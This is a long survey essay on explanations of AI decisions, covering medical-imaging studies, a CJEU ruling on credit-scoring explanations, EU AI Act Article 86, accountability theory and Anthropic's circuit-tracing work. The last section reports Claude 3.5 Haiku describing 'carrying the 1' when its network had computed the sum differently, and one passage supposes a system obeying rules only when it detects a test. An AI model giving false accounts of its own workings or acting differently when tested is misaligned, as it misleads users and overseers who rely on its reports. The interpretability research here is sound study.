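One of the larger experiments appears at first to support giving explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short description. Each radiologist was randomly assigned to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step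 reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those given only a diagnosis.

However, asking GPT-4 for reasoning also changed its answers, which were right in 80 per cent of cases with reasoning and 75 per cent without. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three versions were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. They note that this also removed cases in which the model's help mattered most. A separate analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured reasoning. It is therefore uncertain whether the explanation itself helped.

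The list of five did harm when the top diagnosis and its justification were both wrong. Radiologists then followed the advice 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the other two formats. Overall, radiologists were about as likely to follow advice with an incorrect explanation as advice with a correct one.

Explanations in doctors' own terms have done somewhat better. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested a system trained on dermatologists' annotations to name and locate the features they use to recognise skin cancer. The accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9 per cent with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7 per cent when explanations were added. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. All saw the images with the diagnosis alone first, so familiarity with the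 images may account for some of the gain.

Studies of heat maps have had conflicting results. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which heat maps made radiologists 4.7 points more accurate at finding lung lesions than the AI's output alone. The radiologists became more likely to follow correct advice and to overrule mistakes. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 per cent with a heat map as well. The last increase was not significant.

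The type of explanation and the doctor's experience may account for some of the disagreement. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises two studies of these factors. Prinster and colleagues found that radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the case than with comparisons to typical examples, which fits the ethnographers' preference for situated accounts. Gaube and colleagues found that less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and that experts did not benefit significantly. This is harder to reconcile with the ethnographers' account, because their mammogram readers were experts who struggled to understand the aid.

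These experiments mostly measured individuals reading test cases with fixed explanations, so they provide little evidence about the claims concerning meetings, records and colleagues. But in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) asked nine doctors and five teachers what they would do with information from an AI system, and the doctors' answers included messaging colleagues and phoning a pharmacist. No study described here tested whether a shared record of an aid's past behaviour helps a clinical team make better decisions.

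### Proven accuracy without an explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it worked. By the same reasoning, a mammography system with a low, well-established error rate needs no explanation. A persuasive but false explanation could make its users less careful, a danger that *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls the "white box paradox".

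The best evidence for this position comes from a Swedish trial, MASAI, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet*. They randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary reading by two radiologists. According to Lund University, the AI gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious findings for them. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that cancers missed at screening and found later occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so AI-supported screening was no worse. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, screening correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups, and radiologists had less to read with AI.

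This counts against the ethnographers' account of what went wrong with the older aid. Scores and marks are not reasons, but they supported good screening once the software was accurate and the clinics had reorganised the work around it. MASAI did not compare marks with and without explanations, so explanations might have improved the result further, but good screening evidently did not depend on them.

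Procter and colleagues anticipated the argument from accuracy and gave three replies. One is that average accuracy hides variation. A system may do well on calcifications and badly on masses, or get worse when a hospital buys a new scanner, and staff may struggle to notice this without an account of its behaviour. Regular audits could catch much of the problem, and a heat map might not reveal it at all. But audits are slow in screening, because a missed cancer may take up to two years to appear. An explanation that showed the software responding to the edge of the film could alert staff earlier, provided it was faithful.

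In the R2 trial, the aid's own detection rate was high but did not predict how well people would do with the aid. The error rate that matters is the one radiologists and the software have together in routine use, which is roughly what MASAI measured in Sweden. That rate could differ in a country where radiologists have other habits.

They also reply that professionals have to keep showing that they are trustworthy, however good their record, and that a radiologist who acts on an AI result needs material for her own explanation. She could cite the system's error rate, much as a doctor cites a drug trial. That supports relying on the system in general, but it gives a colleague nothing to examine when two radiologists disagree about a particular mammogram. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* argues that even an explanation that cannot justify the system's output can give clinicians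 evidence to justify their own decisions. One risk is that a plausible heat map in the notes might protect the radiologist even if it has nothing to do with why the software marked the spot.

Some systems may read mammograms without a radiologist. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites the company Vara's September 2026 announcement of a "world-first" European certification for autonomous AI in breast screening. If software clears a mammogram that no radiologist has read and the woman later develops cancer, the clinic can show her the system's error rate. It can also ask a radiologist to examine the mammogram, but the radiologist could explain only what they see in it, not why the software cleared it.

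## A refused phone contract: what the law requires of an explanation

EU law gives people a right to an explanation, not just the software's error rate, when a fully automated decision seriously affects them. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the court papers as CK. A credit assessment company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), had calculated automatically that she was not creditworthy. Her attempt to find out why led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment by the Court of Justice of the European Union on what an explanation of such a decision must contain.

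### A good score and a refusal

CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic of the decision. D&B argued in court that trade secrecy protected everything beyond what it had already told her. It had sent her a score and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this did not let her understand how D&B had reached the score. D&B still sent her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough.

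CK then took the city to Vienna's administrative court, which noticed something odd. According to the information D&B had given her, her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court appointed an expert, who listed what D&B should disclose:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
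- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data earned the same value.

The expert also wanted D&B to disclose the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the explanation. The Vienna court feared that without a check like this, any company could supply false information and the right would be worthless. It asked the Court of Justice what EU law required. In such cases, the Court of Justice interprets the law and the national court then decides the dispute.

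### What the company has to explain

The right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. When a company makes a decision based solely on automated processing, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the person affected can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to that person's data. It reasoned that the right is meant to help people contest such decisions, which the GDPR also allows, and that they cannot do so effectively without understanding the reasons.

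Although the phone operator turned CK away, the duty to explain fell on D&B, which had produced the score. D&B had to explain the result to her in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form. She had to be able to understand which of her data D&B had used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how D&B had used them. Complex calculations do not excuse a company from this duty.

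The company also cannot just send the customer its algorithm or describe every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise or intelligible enough. The formula on the expert's list was therefore not sufficient, and the Court quoted official guidelines under which a company does not necessarily have to disclose it. The Court suggested that the Vienna judges might find it enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

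Suppose a company scores each applicant from 0 to 100 on her age, her address and how often she has moved, and accepts her if the three scores average at least 50. An applicant with scores of 80, 20 and 35 averages 45. The company can truthfully tell her either that it would have accepted her if her address had scored 35, or that it would have accepted her if her record of moves had scored 50. She can understand either explanation without seeing the formula, but the company chooses which one she hears. It can find such explanations by changing one entry and running the program again, even if the program is a neural network that nobody understands.

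Because the Court's phrase includes the word "actually", the explanation must be faithful as well as intelligible. CK could understand a good credit rating, but it did not match the refusal. The Court held that D&B had to explain how it had obtained the result that counted against her. If that result differed from the one it had sent her, D&B had to explain the difference too.

### Who may see a trade secret

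D&B could not decide for itself that secrecy outweighed CK's rights. A company that considers part of the information a trade secret must show that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR, because a member state cannot decide the outcome of every case in advance. In March 2025 the Austrian data protection authority wrote to the financial services trade body to alert it to the judgment (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

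The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, including the list of scores that the expert wanted. CK may therefore receive a short explanation that she cannot check, while a judge sees the material needed to check it. This fits the finding from hospitals that different people need different explanations of the same result. However, it works only if the authority or court has the expertise to compare the explanation with the system.

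### Article 86 and its date

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks, contains a second right to an explanation. Article 86 covers decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk system listed in the Act's third annex, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The person affected is entitled to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86* stresses that the duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that used the output, not the provider that built the system. In a case like CK's, the phone operator would therefore have to give the explanation.

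Article 86 is broader than the GDPR right in one respect, since it does not require the decision to be fully automated. It is also easier to satisfy, because an operator could explain that it refuses everyone whose score falls below a certain level. That describes the system's role without revealing how the system produced the score. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

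The 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, appears to have left the date for Article 86 unchanged. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives that date as 2 August 2026, when the Act generally began to apply, and none of the eleven changes listed in the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* concerns the article. However, European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, confirms that the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III will apply only from 2 December 2027. Companies may argue that a right tied to high-risk systems has little effect until then. The related duty to inform people also has a grace period, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*, so some people may have a right to an explanation without knowing there is anything to ask about.

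### Explaining is not the same as answering for the result

CK won the right to understand why she was refused a phone contract, but the ruling did not entitle her to the contract itself. Even a perfect explanation of D&B's score would not change her situation unless she used it to contest the decision or to claim compensation under other parts of the GDPR.

Porter, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing two features of accountability for AI technologies*, argue that researchers and policymakers often fail to distinguish explaining conduct from bearing its consequences. The paper uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which someone has to explain and justify their conduct to others, who can question and judge it and may impose consequences. One person may have to give the explanation while another bears the consequences. After an accident,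 for example, an employee may have to give evidence in court while the employer pays the damages. Under strict liability, a company has to pay even if it was not at fault, so nobody needs to show that its conduct was right or wrong.

Porter and colleagues also separate three kinds of explanation. Applied to a credit decision, they would look like this:

- *Descriptive:* the system gave the applicant's address a low value.
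- *Causal:* with a different address, she would have been accepted.
- *Normative:* an address is a fair ground for refusing someone a contract, because of such-and-such.

Explainable AI can help describe a decision and, approximately, identify its causes, but the normative explanation has to come from the people who built the system or chose to use it. Porter and colleagues warn that these people may use technical data to avoid giving one. Interpretability research has the same limit, because a complete account of how a network turned an address into a refusal would still not show that the refusal was fair.

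They add that machines cannot explain anything, and that people use technical methods to explain what machines do. Language models now write fluent justifications on request, which makes the first claim less obvious than it was in 2022. But a company that passes on a model's justification must still decide whether to stand by it, because a court can order the company, not the model, to pay compensation.

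### Explanations that shift the blame

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways an explanation might even make it harder to hold the right people responsible.

The first begins with how people blame one another. They consider a person's reasons for acting and assign more blame when an act seems intentional. A system that gives reasons for its decisions may therefore seem to have intentions and deserve blame, which draws attention away from its developers. In earlier experiments, people already blamed algorithms for harm. In one, they blamed AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges.

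The second concerns the people affected by the system's decisions. Some researchers recommended explanations of the form "if your data had been different, the result would have been different" to give people more control. Lima and colleagues think this control is often illusory. An applicant who learns that she needed more collateral can't act on this if she has none, but the explanation may make the refusal seem like her own fault. Developers decide which explanations people receive, so they could exploit both effects.

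The Court of Justice later suggested this kind of explanation for CK. If D&B told her that another address would have produced a better score, that would be true, but it would present D&B's choice to count addresses as a fact about where she lived. The explanation would be less misleading if D&B also told her who had chosen the factors.

Lima and colleagues base their argument on other researchers' findings about blame, intention and trust in algorithms. They did not test whether adding an explanation to a decision changes whom people blame. An explanation could also have the opposite effect, since an applicant who learns that her address counted against her may be angrier with the company than one who receives a bare refusal. Courts can also hold a company responsible whatever the public thinks, although Lima and colleagues expect public opinion to influence legislation. They propose assigning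 duties to developers by law before anything goes wrong, and preferring systems that are simple enough to understand from the start. They also suggest that each explanation could include a statement that the system is not an agent.

### The reasonable person

These rights apply after a decision. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, proposes that AI systems should also behave reasonably in the first place, by a standard that American courts often apply to people. The courts ask what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. This imaginary person differs from the average person, who may occasionally text while driving even though a reasonable person would not.

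In contract cases, courts judge a person's words by how other people would understand them. Rane describes a 1907 case in which an employee named Embry threatened to leave unless the company renewed his contract. The company's president replied, "go ahead, you're all right," and told him not to worry. The company later dismissed Embry, and the president denied having meant to renew the contract. The court held the company to it because a reasonable person could have taken the president's words as a renewal. Garfinkel's account of ordinary talk is similar. Under that account, the words counted as a promise because a competent listener would hear them as one, whatever the president privately intended.

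The same principle covers chatbots. A Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for false information that its chatbot had given a customer. The tribunal had to decide what a customer could reasonably make of the information, not why the chatbot produced it. The same test can also protect a company. An American court rejected a man's claim to a fighter jet that a Pepsi commercial had jokingly offered for reward points, because no reasonable viewer would have taken the offer seriously.

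When judging whether someone was careless, courts ask whether a reasonable person would have taken a precaution. In an 1837 English case, a man ignored his neighbour's warnings about a haystack, which caught fire and burned down the neighbour's property. He argued that he was not intelligent enough to have foreseen the fire, but he lost. Rane concludes that a company cannot excuse the harm its AI system causes by pointing out that such systems are known to be erratic.

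A company can also be liable for harm without having foreseen exactly how it would happen. In 1949 an American company had to pay after a worker cleaned a coin-operated machine with gasoline near a lit heater. A rat ran out of the machine with its fur soaked, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. A fire was predictable, even though the rat's part in it was not. By analogy, a company that knows its model makes strange mistakes should take precautions against them, even if it can't predict which ones the model will make.

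In all these cases, the courts judged people and companies. Rane wants researchers to make reasonable behaviour a goal for the models themselves, by studying what kinds of mistakes they make as well as how many. A system that is wrong once in a thousand cases, in ways no person would expect, may be more dangerous than one that is wrong more often in ways people can foresee. Rane proposes no test of reasonableness and doubts that any single number could capture it. When a trial judge told a jury that "reasonable doubt" was about seven and a half on a scale of ten, Nevada's Supreme Court overturned the result and called the concept "inherently qualitative".

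### Machines that give and take reasons

A more technical plan came from a computer scientist and a legal scholar in Berlin. Benzmüller and Lomfeld (2020), in *Reasonable Machines*, proposed adding a second component, an "ethico-legal governor", to AI systems whose workings are hidden. For a credit decision, it might work as follows:

1. A neural network proposes to refuse an applicant.
2. The governor searches a set of legal and ethical rules, which a regulator has written in formal logic, for an argument that would justify the refusal.
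3. If it finds one, the refusal can go ahead with the argument attached. If not, the governor can block it.
4. People can criticise the argument, and the results can serve as training material for the network.

They also considered using a second neural network to produce the reasons. Its workings would be hidden too, but they thought this mattered less as long as the reasons consistently complied with the rules.

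Benzmüller and Lomfeld defended this by comparing AI systems to people. According to the psychological theories they cite, people often act on intuition and find their reasons afterwards. Society can overlook what prompted an act if both the act and the reasons given for it meet its standards. By the same logic, they wrote, "transparency is not needed" as long as an AI system produces reasons after the event. Their paper is a research plan and reports no working system or experiments.

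The judgment in CK's case requires an explanation to describe the principles "actually applied". Suppose the network refuses an applicant because of her address, and the governor then finds that her income would also justify a refusal. Her income is a legally sound reason, but it is not the one the network applied. If she is given that reason, she might find a better-paid job, apply again and be refused again because of her address. A human clerk could mislead her in the same way, but a company may use one network for all its customers, so false reasons could conceal the same ground for refusal from thousands of people.

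If the governor can block decisions, it can truthfully report that the refusal went ahead because it passed a particular rule, although this doesn't explain why the network proposed the refusal. The second neural network cannot truthfully make a similar report if its reasons have no effect on the decision.

### Whose standard, and who writes it down

Both proposals depend on agreement about what is reasonable. Rane acknowledges that a century or two ago, people would have considered it unreasonable for a woman to be a lawyer. Standards also differ from place to place. An American laboratory might build a system to spot poachers in drone footage of African national parks. Farmers along the park boundaries often have to shoot predators that attack their livestock, and the system could easily mistake the farmers for poachers.

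Courts cope with such disagreement by hearing both sides and revising the standard case by case. Rane therefore wants explanations that laypeople can understand and use to challenge AI systems. Benzmüller and Lomfeld would let the governor draw on several ethical traditions, and they want legitimate political processes to revise its rules. But someone has to write those rules in advance. In a case Rane discusses, the US Supreme Court justices disagreed about whether someone "carries" a gun that is in their car. A programmer would have had to choose one meaning before the case arose, and that choice would have decided how long people spent in prison. Formal rules work better for a ban on using certain data than for a duty to take reasonable care.

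### Conforming to a norm and adhering to it

Even when people agree on a norm, a machine can comply with it in different ways. For example, two drivers might keep to 25 miles an hour on a road with that limit. One has read the sign and would slow down if the limit dropped to 20. The other is driving an old van that can't go any faster. Both conform to the limit, but only the first adheres to it, in the sense that it affects how she drives.

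A credit program that never receives an applicant's ethnic origin is like the van. It conforms to a ban on using ethnic origin until someone adds data from which it can infer that origin. Benzmüller and Lomfeld's governor is closer to the first driver, since changing its rules would change what it blocks. The network behind it might only conform, because the governor stops it whenever it would break the rules.

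Researchers can test for part of this difference from outside. They can change a rule and see whether the system's behaviour changes with it, or point out a breach and see whether the system avoids repeating it. Language models often pass simple tests like these because they can follow a rule written in their instructions. But a system might follow the rule only when it detects a test, and outside testing can miss this. That matters for AI agents that act against their instructions. Adhering to a norm in the full human sense also involves accepting that one can be held responsible for breaking it, which none of these tests assess.

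Most laws require only conformity. A driver who stays under the speed limit commits no offence, whatever her motives. Courts consider a person's state of mind mainly after a breach, to decide whether it was deliberate, reckless or careless. As Rane observes, nobody has settled what intent would mean for a model.

### Which demands need a view inside

The table sorts the main legal demands by the evidence that could settle them.

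| Question for a court or authority | Evidence that could settle it | Is a view inside the model needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Would different data have changed the result? | Running the system again with the data changed | No |
| What role did the system play in the decision? | The deployer's procedures and records | No |
| What did a chatbot's words commit the company to? | What a reasonable customer would have understood | No |
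| Did the company take reasonable care? | Its tests, known failures, precautions and the alternatives it had | Usually not |
| Must the company pay under strict liability? | The harm and the company's connection to it | No |
| What principles did the system actually apply? | The formula, if people wrote one; otherwise the network's computations | For a trained network, often yes |
| Did the system infer a protected characteristic and use it? | Comparisons between groups, then the network's computations | Often yes |

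Evidence from inside a model can be useful even where it isn't essential. For example, if a developer's researchers had found a dangerous pattern inside a model before its release, a court could treat the resulting harm as foreseeable.

The GDPR restricts decisions based on sensitive data such as ethnic origin. Comparing refusals across groups can show that a system treats one group worse, which is enough for many purposes, but it can't show whether the network inferred each applicant's origin from her name and address or used something else that differs between the groups. Researchers would probably have to study the network's computations to find out.

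It is less certain how much the phrase "actually applied" requires when the system is a neural network. If a court accepts a statement of how different data would have changed the result, as the Court of Justice suggested for CK, the company can comply without examining the network's internal workings. The statement would be true, but it would cover only the effect of those changes. If the company claims more, such as that its system bases decisions on payment history, a few reruns may fit the claim even though the network follows another rule that gives the same answers in those cases. A company that used a language model to assess applicants could ask the model for its reasons and send them to the customer. The text would probably be concise and intelligible, but the company might not know whether it was true.

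## Adding 36 and 59: a model's account compared with its mechanism

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025), researchers at Anthropic compared a language model's explanation of an answer with the calculation behind it. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in 2024, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how, it said it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. The researchers found that one part of the network had instead estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two results together gave 95.

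### Building a readable stand-in

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Attention layers, which move information from one token's position to another's, alternate with layers of neurons, simple units that each produce one number. A single neuron often responds to things that seem unrelated, which makes it hard for researchers to read the calculation off the neurons.

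Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a way round this:

1. *Replace the neurons.* The researchers train a second network to reproduce the output of the neuron layers. It has far more units, which they call features, but only a few are active at once. The version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token on average.
2. *Label the features.* They read texts that activate a feature and decide what it stands for. For addition they could be more thorough, and ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.
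3. *Fit the stand-in to one question.* They add correction terms wherever the second network's output differs from the original's, and they copy the original's attention patterns.
4. *Draw a graph.* They calculate how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer. The result is an attribution graph, which runs from the words of the question to the answer.
5. *Simplify it.* They remove the parts that hardly affect the answer and group similar features by hand. Removing about nine-tenths of the features typically loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour that the graph explains.
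6. *Test it on the original model.* They suppress or swap features in the real network and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

The training in the first step balances two aims:

quantity to minimise = (error in reproducing the output)² + λ × (penalty for active features)

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. A higher λ gives fewer active features, which are easier to interpret, but a less accurate copy.

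The contributions in the graph are simple multiplications:

contribution of one feature to another = activity of the first × strength of the connection

A feature adds up the contributions it receives and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose that "one number ends in 6" contributes 6 to a later feature, "the other ends in 9" contributes 5, and the threshold is 8. Neither is enough alone, so the later feature is active only when both are present. Ameisen and colleagues found many features like this in Haiku and called them lookup tables because each stores one entry of an addition table.

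The network needs these entries because one feature cannot detect every pair of digits that adds up to 5 without also responding to other pairs. If the feature were active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both totals would be above its threshold. The same four contributions can be paired as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. Their combined total is unchanged, so at least one of these pairs must also be above the threshold, and the feature would respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The network can avoid this by first looking up particular pairs and then combining the results.

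An example about Dallas shows how the last step works. Given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku correctly answered "Austin". The graph contained a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

### Two routes to 95

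In the graph for 36 + 59, one route dealt only with last digits. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activated a lookup table for that pair, which activated "the sum ends in 5". The other route combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "the sum is near 92". Together, these results give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

Ameisen and colleagues tested both routes by reversing groups of features, setting each to the negative of its normal activity.

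| Features reversed | Effect |
|---|---|
| "Ends in 6" | The model confidently answered 98, and the rough estimate survived |
| "Ends in 9" | The model answered 91 |
| The rough sizes of the two numbers | The estimate was disrupted, and the last-digit route was left alone |
| The lookup table for 6 and 9 | The answers spread over a range of about five numbers |

Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. The first result seems to fit the model adding 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But by the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, and it did not.

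The answer 98 doesn't rule out carrying either, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. The estimate near 92 stayed intact when the last-digit route failed, which is better evidence against carrying. In the carrying method, the tens depend on the ones, so a fault in the ones should have disrupted both. Replacing the lookup table for 6 and 9 with one for 1 and 2 would be a sharper test. Carrying would then give 83, because 1 + 2 carries nothing, while the two routes would give 93, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 3.

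The lookup table for 6 and 9 was also active in text that didn't ask for a sum. One text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year. The volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the lookup table with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The label "6 plus 9" therefore seems to describe what the feature does, not just the sums researchers tested it on.

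### How often the method works

The addition example is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from these. They say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

The second network is also an imperfect copy. Its average normalised error in reproducing Haiku's neuron layers was 21.7 per cent. Ameisen and colleagues also tested a copy of a smaller model without corrections. On prompts selected to exclude the easiest predictions, it predicted the same next token as the original in half of the cases. When the researchers add corrections for a particular question, the outputs match exactly by construction, so the match doesn't show that the two networks work in the same way.

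Only the interventions can show that, and they are fairly coarse. The researchers usually change whole groups of features at once and choose the layers where the change has the most effect. Their predictions were reasonably good for layers soon after the change and much worse for later ones.

The graphs also left out attention. When asked to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, Haiku correctly picked B, 1945. The graph showed only that a feature for text following "B" had led to the answer "B". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, because that depended on where the attention layers attended. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) described a way to add this information to the graphs.

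The labels can also be wrong. The researchers first looked only at ordinary texts and mistook a "6 plus 9" feature for one that meant "the sum ends in 5". They discovered the mistake because they could test every two-digit sum. Nobody can list every possible refusal or insult, so similar mistakes there would be harder to catch.

Outsiders can't repeat the work on Haiku without access to its internals, but they can try the method on other models. According to Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, several groups have re-implemented it for open models, whose weights anyone can download. The finding about addition also has independent support. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier studied individual neurons in other models and concluded that these models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of partial rules that together favour the right answer.

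### Reading the neurons directly

Much of the uncertainty comes from studying a copy of the network. In late 2026 several researchers argued that people could read the original after all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reconsidered a neuron that he and his colleagues had found in an image-recognition network. It responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and became a standard example of a neuron that mixes unrelated things. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape that cats and cars share.

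Cammarata also examined a language model, Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He estimates that about 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7 per cent of a model's neurons as interpretable. He attributes much of the difference to better tools and newer models, but the new percentages also depend on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as one job that grew, but someone else might count two.

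His colleagues tested the idea more formally on another Qwen model (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*). They switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activity in the parts they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, another model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text 95 per cent of the time. Random text makes this an easy test, and a harder one would use passages on nearly the same subject.

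In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model activated on a question about a password-cracking tool and on another about the Gospels. In both cases it promoted the word "John", which is part of the tool's name, John the Ripper, and the name of the fourth Gospel's author. Across their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer.

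These findings partly reverse the comparison in *Circuit Tracing*, where the trained features had beaten neurons on every measure. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already reported that neurons can describe a computation with as few active parts as features from another popular method, and traced calculations directly through neurons. If this holds up widely, researchers can do without the copy and its errors.

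But a network with readable parts can still be hard to understand as a whole. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Chris Potts of Stanford University, quoted in *Media Monitor*, thought Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, also quoted there, estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of the top models' workings was understood.

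### A good reason for 95 and a false report of its cause

Haiku's reply about carrying the 1 correctly shows that 36 and 59 make 95, and anyone can check the steps. But it was false as a report of what had happened in the network. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) cites a relevant distinction between an explanation, which says how a system arrived at a result, and a justification, which answers "why should we believe the prediction is correct?"

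The reply could be defended on the grounds that the question was ambiguous. A teacher who asks "How did you get that?" often wants to see a method that works, and a pupil who guessed correctly may sensibly work out the sum before replying. If the question is read this way, the reply was accountable in Garfinkel's sense, because it was recognisable as an explanation of a sum and suited the person asking. But it was in the past tense and described steps the model was supposed to have taken, so a user would naturally take it as a report of what it had done.

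The difference matters mainly to someone who wants to know when the model will go wrong. If the model carried, its mistakes should be concentrated in sums that need a carry. If it combines an estimate with a last digit, it should make mistakes when the estimate is off by more than about five, whether or not the sum needs a carry. A developer who believed the model's reply might give it extra practice at carrying, which would not address the actual weakness.

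Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch comes from training. In their account, the model learned to explain sums by imitating training text in which people describe carrying, but it learned to add because training adjusted the network until the answers came out right. Nothing required its explanation to match its method. This is plausible, but the researchers traced how the model produced the number 95, not how it produced the explanation.

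Haiku gave its answer before it generated its explanation about carrying, so the explanation could not have helped produce the answer. If a model writes out its working first, it may use that working to reach the answer, and researchers have to test whether it does.

### People misreport causes too

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people often cannot report what caused their own behaviour. In one of the studies in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

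In another study, people memorised pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. When asked why, they said Tide was the best-known brand, their mother used it, or they liked the box.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people in such situations infer the cause of their behaviour from shared ideas about what usually causes it, rather than observing it. Outsiders who hear a description of the situation tend to make the same guess. People's own reports can still be true when the real cause is obvious. Someone who had never seen Haiku would also have guessed that it carried the 1, so its reply is no evidence that Haiku had special access to the calculation.

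Anthropic made a similar comparison in its summary of the research, pointing out that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work. So it would be unfair to say a model can give no account of itself unless it can describe its activations. But Haiku's failure differs somewhat from the human one. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can often report what they were attending to or trying to do, even when they can't report the process that led to a judgement. A person who has carried a 1 on paper can also remember writing it down. Haiku described several intermediate steps of the kind a person could report, but those steps had not taken place.

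### Can a model learn to report on itself?

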